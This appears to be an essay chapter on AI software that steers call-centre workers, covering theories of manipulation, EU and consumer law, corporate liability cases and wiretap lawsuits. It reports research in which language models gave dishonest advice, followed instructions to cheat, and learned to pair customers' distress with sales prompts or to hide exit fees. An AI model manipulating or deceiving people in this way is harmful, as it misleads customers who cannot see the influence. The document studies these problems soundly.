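Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling counts as manipulation, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. The account is consistent, but it means calling a prompt manipulative doesn't settle whether a customer should object to it. The account is more useful to employers, because it suggests what they could change. A company could require every sales prompt to state a reason that applies to the customer on the line, and drop prompts that don't, even if they sell well.

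In 2021 Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most AI systems couldn't understand causes. Current language models can explain why a plan suits a particular customer. Whether a coaching tool does so will depend largely on its objective.

### Four features for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues propose four features to consider when an AI system influences people, and describe problems with each. They don't offer a single definition of manipulation.

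A system has an **incentive** to influence someone if doing so raises its score in training. The phone company's software has an incentive to influence all three customers and also the worker, since a prompt can't lead to a sale if the worker skips it. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it.

Intent is difficult to measure, but a definition of manipulation that omits it can include accidents. For example, the software might have offered insurance after a sign of distress just once, while trying out prompts at random, which is different from doing it regularly because it works.

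Covertness comes in degrees. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. A customer on a call with a worker steered by AI usually knows none of these things.

One definition of harm compares how a person fared with how they would have fared without the action. By this measure, the widow loses £12 a month and the man on the cheaper plan gains £15. But if the worker would have sold the widow the same insurance without the software's prompt, the software may have made no difference to her.

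The table applies each account to the three calls.

| | Scarcity warning | Empathy cue, then insurance | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Possibly, because the timing is hidden | Yes, if someone meant to hide it | No, it exploits no weakness |
| Noggle's 1996 account | Not by a sincere worker | Not by a sincere worker | No |
| Faulty mental states, judged objectively | Yes, if it creates undue urgency | Yes, if sympathy makes the insurance seem better than it is | No |
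| Klenk's account | Yes, if the company cared only about sales | Yes, if the company cared only about sales | Yes, if the company cared only about keeping customers |
| Carroll and colleagues' features | Incentive and covertness, with intent and harm uncertain | Incentive, covertness and probably harm, with intent uncertain | Incentive and covertness, but no harm |

The accounts differ on the cheaper plan because Klenk looks at how the company chose the prompt, while the others give more weight to the prompt's effect on the customer. They differ on the widow mainly because of the worker's sincerity.

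### What a sincere worker changes

A sincere worker probably makes the influence more hidden. Radim Belohrad, another philosopher whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Nobody does this on the call with the widow. The worker's kindness is real, and the employer, which wants a sale, isn't on the line to project anything. A customer who listens for insincerity won't hear any, and if she asks whether the sympathy is real, the worker can truthfully say yes.

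A worker's sincerity makes the influence less manipulative only if it changes what the customer hears. A worker who cares whether the widow needs insurance might leave out the offer or tell her she doesn't have to decide today. But if the worker feels sorry for her and still reads out the offer, the sympathy makes the prompt more effective. A worker who believes the line may not be manipulating her, but that doesn't show that she was treated well.

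An employer can address manipulation before philosophers agree on how to define it. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, settling the definition matters less than identifying the specific feature that makes people call an influence manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem. In the widow's case, that feature is the link between her distress and the offer. The phone company could remove the link by blocking sales prompts for the rest of any call in which the software detects distress. It would lose some sales, including a few to people who would have been glad to have the product.

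### The ban in the AI Act

*European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarises Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. The article prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely.

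The phone company couldn't escape the ban just by showing that it never aimed to distort anyone's decision, because an effect is enough. But the word "purposefully" makes intention matter when the technique is manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), written before the Act became law, proposed interpreting this wording through incentives, intent and covertness, with much the same definition of a system's intent as Carroll and colleagues use. On that reading, software could be purposefully manipulative even if no human wanted it to be, if it regularly followed distress with a sales prompt because this raised sales, but not if it did so once by accident.

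The ban may still cover a call when a human worker speaks to the customer. The European Parliament's 2023 version, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, covered distorting one person's behaviour in a way that harms "another person", and the final Act kept those words. A customer's lawyer could therefore argue that the software distorted the customer's decision through the worker, or that it distorted the worker's decision and harmed the customer.

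The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. If the widow pays for the insurance for two years, she loses £288, which may not count as significant. If 50,000 customers each lost that much, the total would be £14.4 million. The Act also mentions harm to groups, but it isn't obvious that many small losses add up to significant harm. The scarcity warning would be even harder to bring under the ban, and the cheaper plan harms nobody.

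Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm. Software that targeted people in serious debt might meet that description, but the article doesn't list grief as a source of vulnerability.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these bans. They don't exempt selling. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that websites are barred from using AI to trick people into spending money, and Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, notes that the ban on manipulation also helps prevent harmful AI-driven advertising. The guidelines aren't binding, so courts could interpret the Act differently.

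### Consumer law and the honest mistake

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law from 2005, fits these calls better. It doesn't mention AI and doesn't require significant harm. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), the Court of Justice of the EU explained that a practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to lead the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

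A later case shows how little the seller's intention matters. Crowell & Moring's *EU Companies Beware!* (2015) describes a long-term customer of UPC, a Hungarian cable company, who wanted to end his contract. UPC gave him the wrong information about how long the contract lasted, and he had to pay extra because he relied on it.

The Hungarian consumer authority fined UPC, but a Budapest court cancelled the fine. Legalcy Avocats' *Illustration of the notion of disloyal commercial practice by companies against consumers* lists the court's reasons: UPC hadn't intended to mislead anyone, the mistake was isolated and affected a single customer, and the customer could have checked the date elsewhere.

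The Court of Justice disagreed in *UPC Magyarország* (2015) and classified UPC's false answer to a subscriber as a misleading commercial practice. According to Eubelius' *The non-recurring communication of erroneous information to one single consumer*, the rules cover what an after-sales service tells a single subscriber, and the false answer had kept this one from making an informed choice. A company whose worker sincerely reads out a false prompt would be in much the same position as UPC.

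The scarcity warning is true, so it would be misleading only if it was likely to deceive the average customer in some other way. For example, customers might take it to mean that the handset was about to sell out when the company expected 500 more the next morning.

The Directive also bans practices that are unfair without being misleading. Under Hungary's version of this rule, as translated by GVH, the country's competition authority, the seller must have both fallen short of the skill and care that people can reasonably expect and appreciably reduced the customer's ability to make an informed decision, in a way that is likely to change what the customer does. This test is closer to Klenk's idea of carelessness than to any theory based on a wish to mislead. An employer that never checked when its software prompted sales would struggle to show it took reasonable care.

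Courts may find it hard to apply the average-consumer test to a prompt that the software chose for one person at one moment. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar concern that a company may produce too many versions of a personalised advert to monitor or recover them all. Call centres that record every conversation and log every prompt should be able to recover the evidence more easily.

For practices that affect a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, the Directive's standard is the average member of that group rather than the average consumer, if the seller could reasonably have foreseen the effect. It names mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, so a recent bereavement may not qualify. But the Directive's test for aggressive selling may still help the widow. Courts consider whether the seller exploited a misfortune that it knew about and that was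 serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The worker knew that the widow's husband had died, and the software had detected her distress before it prompted the offer, so the company would find it hard to deny knowing.

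## Who is responsible for what the worker was prompted to say?

Suppose a worker rings a customer to sell a new phone contract. The software drafts a sentence promising that the customer can leave at any time without a fee, and the worker reads it out. But the contract runs for two years, and leaving early can cost £300. The customer signs, pays £40 a month and learns about the fee when she tries to cancel. A model trained on successful sales could easily produce such a promise, since customers like hearing it.

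A customer who hears a false claim will probably blame the worker who made it. A fair division of responsibility between the worker, the employer and the vendor depends on who could have stopped the claim, who knew it was false and who gained from it.

### Would the worker refuse to lie?

The worker on this call believed the sentence. A worker who knew about the fee could leave the sentence out, which is the main reason to think a human in the middle protects customers. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested how well people resist advice to lie for money.

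Researchers paid 367 people to write advice for strangers who would roll a die and report the result. Some advisers could earn a bonus if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small language model, to write both kinds of advice.

Next, 1,817 other people rolled a die in private and reported the number. Each point was worth 50p, although only one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports would average 3.5. The table gives the results for people who didn't know whether a human or an AI had written their advice.

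| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone was honest | 3.50 | 16.7% |
| No advice | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest advice from an AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest advice from a human | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest advice from an AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest advice from a human | 4.58 | 38.9% |

People lied a little without any advice, and their average report exceeded 3.5 by 0.48. Dishonest advice from the AI raised that excess to 1.09, and human advice had about the same effect. Two-thirds of the people who read the AI's dishonest advice still didn't report a six, so many of them resisted it at least partly.

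Honest advice made no detectable difference. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a reminder to be accurate will offset a bonus that rewards inaccuracy. A reminder might work better on a recorded call, where the employer can check what the worker said.

Telling people that an AI had written the advice also made no difference. Those who knew reported 4.61 on average after dishonest advice, compared with 4.59 for those who didn't. People who had to guess the source were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), an earlier version of the experiment with the older model GPT-2, found the same pattern. Reports averaged 4.99 after dishonest advice from the AI and 4.22 after honest advice or none.

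The advice seems to have worked partly by making lying look normal. Among people who knew the source, those who read dishonest advice thought lying was more common and rated it more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who read honest advice did (28). They assigned more responsibility to themselves than to the adviser. On a scale from 0 (entirely my responsibility) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), the average answer was 28 when the adviser was an AI and 27 when it was a human.

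Leib and colleagues warn that sales-coaching software might learn to give dishonest advice. They also ran a version in which the human advisers earned the same amount as their readers, much as a manager and a salesperson might both earn more from a sale. The results were similar to those for dishonest advice.

A sales call differs from the experiment in ways that could make workers either more or less honest. The participants took a small sum from researchers they never met, while a worker can hear the customer and may feel worse about cheating her. But the participants had seen the die, so they knew when they were lying. A worker who reads out a claim about exit fees may not know what the contract says, and so could repeat a lie without realising it.

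### When people tell the machine what to do

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied influence in the opposite direction, from human to AI, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). People told a machine how to report die rolls for them, and again earned more for higher reported numbers.

Some people had to give a machine exact rules for reporting die rolls. Others chose its training data, or set it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than one in five were when they only had to set the machine a goal.

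In other experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or a human helper. They didn't always ask the model to cheat more than they asked the human to. But the models were far more likely than the human helpers to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. Köbis and colleagues reduced this compliance by adding a safeguard written for the task, though they usually couldn't eliminate it.

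An employer that tells its software to maximise sales is in much the same position as the people who set a goal. Nobody has to type "hide the exit fee" for the software to learn to do it, and a manager who would never give a worker that order can still benefit. On a steered call, this could combine with the effect that Leib and colleagues found, because the employer gives the software a goal that encourages cheating and the software then gives the worker dishonest advice.

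Neither team tested the whole chain, from AI system to worker to customer. But the human helpers' greater reluctance suggests that a worker would refuse to tell some lies that a chatbot would tell. This protection is strongest when the lie is obvious. The helpers knew they were being told to cheat, but the worker selling the phone contract saw only an ordinary sentence.

### Who gets the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator who takes the blame protects the technology and whoever built it.

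Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, summarise two of Elish's examples. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators got almost all the blame, although the plant's filters had known problems and its controls gave a poor picture of what was happening inside. After Air France Flight 447 crashed, people blamed human error, although faulty speed sensors had started the trouble and imprecise alarms made it harder for the crew to recover.

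A prompted worker could easily end up in the same position. On the recording, the worker makes a false promise. If the employer doesn't keep a record of the prompts, or doesn't look at it, it will look as if the worker made the promise up.

#### When people know about the AI

Hohenstein and Jung found that when people know an AI is involved, they may blame the AI. In their experiment, students messaged a stranger and tried to agree on which of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The stranger worked for the researchers and followed a script that either helped the pair to agree or made agreement impossible. Some pairs used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, an app that suggested replies the user could send with one tap.

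Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome. When the conversation failed, they gave their partner 83.5% of the blame on average on WhatsApp and 64% on Allo, where they gave the AI about 16%. The share they took themselves barely changed. A few students blamed the AI heavily and many hardly blamed it, so its typical share was lower than the average. When the conversation succeeded, students gave the AI almost no credit. They also trusted their partner more on Allo, even when the partner had refused to cooperate.

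The partner never sent any of the AI's suggestions, so the students were partly blaming the AI for a failure that a human script had caused. The exact numbers are weak evidence because only 48 students had a conversation that failed, and the two apps differed in more than the suggested replies.

The result still suggests that keeping the AI's role secret may matter a lot to the worker. The students could blame the AI because they knew about it. A customer who has never heard of live prompts can blame only the worker or the company. If she later learns about the AI, she may forgive the worker. But if she thinks of the AI as an independent culprit, she may also forgive an employer that deserves the blame.

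Outsiders may judge workers differently from how workers judge themselves. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, people rated their own responsibility, while *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined how observers punish people who received advice. Observers punished selfish choices less harshly when the advice had encouraged selfishness. The punishment was about the same for AI and human advice, but observers considered people more responsible for a selfish choice when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a person. A worker who says "the software told me to" might therefore get some leniency, but be considered more responsible than one who says "my manager told me to".

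#### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different danger, that nobody is properly responsible. People usually hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour if that person could control and foresee it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that blaming them would then be unfair, and called the result a responsibility gap.

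The false promise about the exit fee seems to be such a case. The vendor did not write it, the employer did not see it before the call, and the worker had no reason to doubt it.

A vendor that trains a model on successful sales calls can expect it to learn some false or misleading lines, even if the vendor can't predict the wording. It can run the software on test calls before selling it and compare the claims with the contract. The employer chooses the objective, knows its own fees, and can search its recordings for false promises or switch the software off. Both can act before the worker decides to read out a line, and their decisions affect far more customers.

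Matthias's argument is stronger for a rare error that appears despite careful testing. But even if no one is to blame for the error, that doesn't mean the customer should bear the loss. A company can owe her a refund simply because it chose to use a tool that sometimes makes mistakes and kept the money it made from this one.

### Two innocent minds

The law was dealing with divided knowledge long before AI. In England, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. A chapter on the High Court of Australia's website explains that this rule, called vicarious liability, makes one person or company liable for the liability of another. A worker who honestly believed the promise hasn't deceived anyone in the legal sense, so there is no deceit for the employer to answer for under this rule.

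The customer might argue that the company as a whole was dishonest, because its contracts department knew about the fee while its worker denied there was one. The English Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952).

Mr and Mrs Armstrong bought a bungalow for £2,400 from a man called Strain. Strain's estate agent, Skinner, had told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared, and it turned out that the bungalow had subsided four times before. Strain knew facts that made Skinner's statement untrue but didn't know that Skinner was making it, and Skinner didn't know those facts.

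The trial judge, Devlin, found that fraud had not been proved against either man, though he cleared Strain only "with reservations". The Armstrongs argued that the law treats an owner and his agent as one person, and that this person knew the truth and told the falsehood. Devlin replied that two innocent states of mind can't be added together to make a dishonest one. The Court of Appeal agreed.

According to a summary of the trial ruling in *Armstrong v Strain*, Devlin also distinguished two meanings of knowing a fact. Someone may have heard it once and filed it away, or may be fully conscious of it. Only conscious knowledge counts for deceit. An exit fee stored in a company's database, which nobody thinks about during the sale, looks much more like filed-away knowledge.

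#### The limits of the rule

An employer can't use this rule to escape liability by deliberately keeping its workers ignorant. If the owner of a house withholds the truth from an agent in the hope that the agent will mislead a buyer, the owner is liable for fraud. An employer is also liable if one employee knowingly supplies false information and an innocent colleague passes it on. If a manager at the phone company knew the promise was false and left it in the software because it sold contracts, the worker's honesty wouldn't protect the company.

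Since *Derry v Peek*, a House of Lords decision of 1889, English law has also treated a statement as fraudulent if the speaker is reckless, meaning that they don't care whether it is true. Singleton, a Court of Appeal judge, thought that if a company officer says something untrue while many other officers know the facts, a court may well find that the speaker didn't believe it or didn't care whether it was true.

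That reasoning fits a manager who signs a false letter better than a worker who has three seconds to read a prompt. The worker usually has some reason to trust the employer's wording. A court looking for recklessness would do better to examine the managers who approved the software, but under *Armstrong v Strain* it would still have to find that at least one of them had a dishonest state of mind.

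The customer has other options. One is to claim negligence, which the Armstrongs' lawyer wanted to argue, but an earlier decision prevented it, and English courts accepted such claims only from the 1960s. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a company's representative tells a consumer about a service can become part of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. The phone company might therefore have to honour the promise that the customer could leave for free. Consumer law can also treat an honest mistake as a misleading practice, as the UPC case in Hungary showed.

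*Armstrong v Strain* still leaves the customer with remedies, but it makes fraud hard to establish against a company whose knowledge is scattered. This gives companies little reason to bring that knowledge together. A manager who checks the prompts against the contract may discover a false claim and become dishonest by keeping it, but failing to check is innocent unless a court decides it was reckless.

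### Can a company's system show what it intended?

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, proposes looking for a company's intentions in its systems instead of in one employee's mind. Under this theory, called systems intentionality, a company shows what it intends through the procedures and policies it adopts and keeps using. A process that connects a series of steps to a result can reveal a purpose even if no individual worker has that purpose.

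In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), two judges of the High Court of Australia drew on Bant's work. The case concerned a private college that sold online courses through sales agents. The government paid the fees, which ranged from A$13,000 to A$20,000 for part of the period the case covered, and the student then owed the government that amount plus 20%. The debt arose in instalments, starting two weeks into the course. Agents earned a commission of 20% of the fee once a student had passed an instalment date.

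The college knew that some agents misled people and that others signed up people who couldn't do the course. It had two safeguards. An employee rang each applicant, usually about two days after the application and without the agent present, to check that they understood the debt. The college also withdrew students before they owed anything if they didn't log in and couldn't be reached.

Agents complained that enrolment was too difficult, and revenue fell. In September 2015 the college removed both safeguards. Instead, the agent who had recruited the applicant phoned the college and was usually present while the applicant answered mostly yes-or-no questions.

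| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | A$326,125 (August 2015) | A$18.9 million (December 2015) |
| Students who withdrew before owing anything | About 50% (January to August) | 24% (October) |
| Students in debt who didn't complete a single unit | 81.9% | 98.9% |

About 6,000 people enrolled after the change and went into debt, and 86.5% of them never even logged in to the learning system.

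The college argued that it had never wanted agents to misbehave and that poor risk management isn't the same as unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law prohibits. All the judges dismissed its appeal.

Justice Edelman explained how a company can intend something that nobody there desires. A person who flies from London to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. In the same way, the college intended to enrol more unsuitable students because that was its means of making a profit. The regulator didn't have to find an employee who had personally chosen that means.

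Justice Gordon listed kinds of evidence that can reveal a company's system, including internal scripts, pay criteria, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. An employer that steers its workers will usually have all of these. A log of its live prompts would be better evidence than most scripts, since it can show what the software suggested, to whom and when.

#### Applying it to the false promise

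Suppose the phone company's software used to remind workers to mention the exit fee, but managers turned the reminder off because it reduced sales, although they knew that many customers misunderstood the contract. This would closely resemble what the college did. A court that followed Edelman's reasoning could find that the company intended to sell contracts to people who didn't know about the fee, even if every worker was honest.

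The comparison is weaker if the software learned the false promise by itself and nobody noticed. The college's managers had seen complaints and had learned from an audit of a partner's courses what happened without such safeguards. A phone company in its first week with new software may have had no such warning. After 200 complaints about the same sentence, the company would find it much harder to call the sentence an accident of the software.

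The decision doesn't overrule *Armstrong v Strain*. It comes from another country, and it applies a statute that expressly covers "a system of conduct or pattern of behaviour". The case didn't involve AI, but Edelman's account allows a court to attribute the actions of automated processes to a company when they arise from a system that senior people authorised.

The judges also found one manager personally liable. Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, had chaired the meeting where managers came to expect the change, and he oversaw its introduction. He argued that he hadn't known the conduct was unconscionable. The High Court of Australia held that he only had to know the facts that made it unconscionable. A manager who knowingly turns off the reminder about exit fees couldn't use the defense that he thought it was normal business.

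### What did the vendor know?

The vendor is further from the customer and may have sold the same software to hundreds of honest companies. This may matter to whether the vendor is an accessory, someone who is liable for their part in another's wrong. Edelman pointed out that if accessory liability did not require intention, a manufacturer of kitchen knives could be liable for murder.

While a vendor of coaching software knows nothing about how an employer uses it, its position is similar to that of a knife manufacturer, which doesn't usually adjust the knife for each buyer or learn what the buyer cuts. But a vendor may help write the prompts workers receive, retrain the model on the employer's sales and see which sentences work best. These activities give it more control over the prompts and more opportunity to notice a false one.

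In the United States, the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans sellers and telemarketers from misrepresenting such things as the cost of a product or important restrictions on it. It also bans anyone from giving them substantial assistance while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking the rule's main provisions.

The FTC's guidance lists supplying a telemarketer with a script as an example of help that might be substantial assistance. Casual help, such as cleaning the telemarketer's office, doesn't count. If a printed script can be substantial assistance, a live prompt that supplies the same sentence at the right moment probably can be too.

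The vendor's knowledge would usually decide the case. Suppose an FTC-regulated American seller uses the false promise about exit fees. A vendor that only rents out the software and can't see the calls probably doesn't know, while one whose staff read the transcripts and recommend the sentence to increase sales probably does. The words "consciously avoids knowing" are aimed at a vendor that receives complaints about false promises and decides not to open the logs.

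This makes the American rule better suited to steered calls than a rule that requires the vendor to share the seller's dishonest purpose. The American rule still doesn't cover a vendor that is merely careless. A vendor can also become directly involved in the wrongdoing by designing prompts around a client's commercial goals, as in the case Practice Fusion settled over its opioid alert.

### Control, knowledge and benefit

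The same false promise can come from an honest mistake, negligence or fraud. In the honest case, the company introduced the exit fee that morning, its usually reliable update failed, and it corrected the prompt by the afternoon. In the negligent case, complaints arrived for three months and nobody checked. In the fraudulent case, a manager read the complaints, saw that the promise raised sales and left it in the prompt. The table shows one reasonable way to divide responsibility in each case, though not every legal system would follow it.

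| | Worker | Employer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No blame | Little blame, but should put the customer right | Little or none, unless its software caused the failed update |
| Negligence | Little, unless the worker had noticed the problem | Most of the blame | Some, if it could see the complaints or hadn't tested for false claims |
| Fraud | None if kept ignorant, a real share if the worker knew | Most of the blame | A large share if it knew or chose not to find out |

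Blame depends most on knowledge. The worker says the same words in all three cases and is blameless in each as long as they have no reason to doubt what they are saying. A worker who has heard ten customers complain about the fee does have reason for doubt, and should at least report the problem and stop making the promise.

How much a person could reasonably have done depends on how much control they had. If the employer scores workers on how closely they follow the prompts, a worker may lose money by leaving out a false sentence, so relaying it is more understandable. The employer chose that penalty and can't fairly treat the worker's compliance as a free decision. The employer can also correct the prompt for every customer at once, while a worker who refuses to read it out protects only the customers on their own calls.

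Who benefited matters most for deciding who should pay. The customer's contract brings in £960 over two years, and the worker might get a £5 bonus from that. The company has no good reason to keep money it got through a false promise, even if the promise was an honest mistake. But benefit is a poor guide to blame. A shareholder may profit from the fraud without knowing about it, and a vendor on a fixed fee may gain nothing extra from a sentence it knows is false.

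An employer could make this division easier to apply by storing each prompt with the call recording, the software version and any warning from the worker. This record would show whether the worker invented a promise or only relayed it. It would also preserve evidence against the employer, so the law may have to require employers to keep it.

### When the worker has no choice

In scam compounds, many of them in Southeast Asia, criminal groups force people to defraud strangers online. Recruiters often lure these workers with false offers of ordinary jobs. The bosses then take their passports, confine them and threaten or beat those who refuse or miss their targets. The workers typically pose as a friend or romantic partner and eventually persuade the victim to send money or invest in a fake scheme.

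These groups used scripts before they had AI, and now they also use language models. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), based partly on interviews with people who had been inside such operations, found that the models were already widely used there. The models can translate messages and draft replies, so a worker can hold an affectionate conversation in a language they barely speak.

This resembles a steered sales call, in which software drafts the words, a person relays them, and someone else collects most of the money. But here the worker often knows that the whole conversation is a fraud. A worker threatened with violence is still less guilty than the boss, because no one could reasonably expect them to refuse and risk being hurt.

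International guidance on human trafficking recommends not punishing victims for crimes that their traffickers compelled them to commit. This can be hard to apply because some workers join willingly, while others start under threat and later earn commission or supervise newcomers. Investigators have to find out what each worker could have refused at the time, and they may learn little about that from a log of fluent, affectionate messages when software wrote them.

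A call-centre worker who might lose a bonus isn't in a comparable position. If the worker knows the promise about the exit fee is false and keeps making it, the pressure explains the choice and may reduce the blame, but the worker still shares responsibility with the employer that set the bonus.

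## What has the customer agreed to?

People who phone a company often hear that it may record the call for quality and training purposes. This suggests that a supervisor might play the recording to a new employee. On a steered call, software may also transcribe the conversation as it happens, send it to a vendor and use it to choose what the worker says next.

The recording notice runs together three different consents:

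- consent to analysis, which covers recording the call and letting software study it, perhaps on another company's computers
- consent to influence, which covers letting an AI help to persuade the customer
- consent to the purchase (or, in a clinic, to the treatment), which covers what the customer gets, what it costs and how to get out of it

A customer can give some of these kinds of agreement without giving the others. The man who moved to the cheaper phone plan heard the notice and knew what he was buying, but nobody told him that software had suggested it. He agreed to the recording and the purchase but not to the influence, though he probably wouldn't complain. If the worker who promised that there was no exit fee had begun by saying that an AI was listening and suggesting offers, the customer would have agreed to the analysis and the influence, but her agreement to the contract would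 still rest on a falsehood. If an assistant in a furniture shop openly reads suggestions from a tablet but doesn't mention that the tablet's microphone sends the conversation to a vendor, the shopper has accepted the influence but not the analysis.

A patient who lets an AI scribe listen to a visit has agreed to note-taking, but not to having the scribe prompt the doctor about drugs, let alone to taking those drugs. Even the record of consent may be wrong. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, describe two California lawsuits in which patients allege that AI tools recorded their visits without consent and then wrote in the notes that the patients had agreed.

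### Does hidden steering undermine the purchase?

Suppose a worker says "I'd go for the bigger plan myself" because that sentence is on the screen. The customer takes it as the opinion of someone who deals with these plans all day. She doesn't know it comes from software that ranks plans partly by profit. If knowing this would have led her to refuse the plan, she bought it because of a mistake that the company created and could easily have corrected.

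The company can reply that customers never consented to scripts or sales training either. Combined Insurance's sellers didn't tell householders that the jokes were memorised, and courts don't cancel a sale because the seller practised. Anyone who calls a phone company knows that it wants to sell them something. They agree to a plan at a price, which they can do without knowing why the worker brought it up.

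This is a good reply to the claim that hidden steering always invalidates a purchase, but it depends on customers knowing roughly what sellers do, so that they can allow for it. Most people know that salespeople are trained, but far fewer know that software may be choosing the salesperson's next sentence because the customer has just hesitated. If steering becomes common knowledge, the objection will be weaker.

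A live prompt can also use what the customer has just revealed, which a printed script could do little with. Someone who mentions losing their job to explain a late payment is asking for patience, and didn't offer the information to help the company pick a product. Companies have long hidden their methods, but that doesn't show that customers agreed to them.

A reasonable test is whether the steering misrepresented something the customer relied on, including whose opinion they were hearing. Recommending the cheaper plan passes, but saying "I'd go for the bigger plan myself" fails unless the worker really would. The worker could instead describe what the bigger plan includes.

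Patients have a stronger claim to know what influenced a recommendation, because they rely on the doctor's independence. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor treated a man for leukaemia and used his cells to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. California's Supreme Court held that doctors seeking a patient's consent must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their medical judgement.

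That rule would have done little for patients whose doctors saw Practice Fusion's opioid alert. Those doctors had no stake in the drug and generally wouldn't have known about the sponsor's commercial aims. Even if they had disclosed all their own interests, their patients wouldn't have learned that an opioid maker had paid for the alert. Influence can also be hidden when there is no commercial sponsor. In the Penn trials, an ethics board waived the requirement for patients to consent to the prompts, although patients could still refuse the conversation or the treatment.

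### The California wiretap lawsuits

Customers have mostly sued over the analysis of their calls. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from 1967, forbids outsiders to listen in on a call without the consent of everyone on it. It lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving that they lost money, which helps explain why there are so many lawsuits.

This part of the law doesn't treat a company as eavesdropping on its own calls. The lawsuits therefore depend on whether the software vendor is a separate listener or only supplies a tool, like the maker of a tape recorder.

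#### *Ambriz v. Google*

Misael Ambriz sued Google in 2023 over a call to Verizon. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024) summarises the allegations. Google's software first answers the caller as a virtual agent. If the call then goes to a human worker, the software allegedly keeps recording and analysing it to support the worker in real time.

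A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2024 because the law exempts telephone companies and their agents. Ambriz amended the complaint, and other plaintiffs joined. The service's users also included Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*.

In February 2025 the judge let the case continue. California courts had been using two tests to decide whether a vendor is a separate listener. Under the "extension" test, the vendor counts as part of the company that hired it unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Under the "capability" test, the vendor is a separate listener if it could use them that way, even if it never does. The judge chose the capability test, following the earlier case *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (Goodwin, *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims*, 2025).

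Google's terms of service gave it a conditional right to use the data. The judge counted this against Google, reasoning that the company wouldn't reserve a right to do something it couldn't do, according to Top Class Actions (2025). The ruling decided only that the plaintiffs had described a possible violation, not that Google had committed one.

In August 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that Google can't rely on consent from the privacy policies of the companies that use its software, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). In September Google again asked the court to dismiss the case, which was now on its third amended complaint, and said the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions", according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

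#### How other cases have gone

Other California judges have adopted the capability test. One applied it in August 2025 to ConverseNow, whose AI takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Another applied it in November 2025 to Invoca, whose software turns customers' calls into searchable transcripts and reports. Farley and Saladrigas note that the plaintiffs also alleged that Invoca actually used the data.

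Federal law protects customers less, since it usually requires only one party's consent, which the company can give. In January 2026 an Illinois court also dismissed a federal claim against RingCentral, which provides phone services to dental clinics. The law exempts interception by a communications provider in the ordinary course of its business, and RingCentral sells an "AI-powered" phone service. A provider may therefore find AI analysis easier to defend if the analysis is central to its product.

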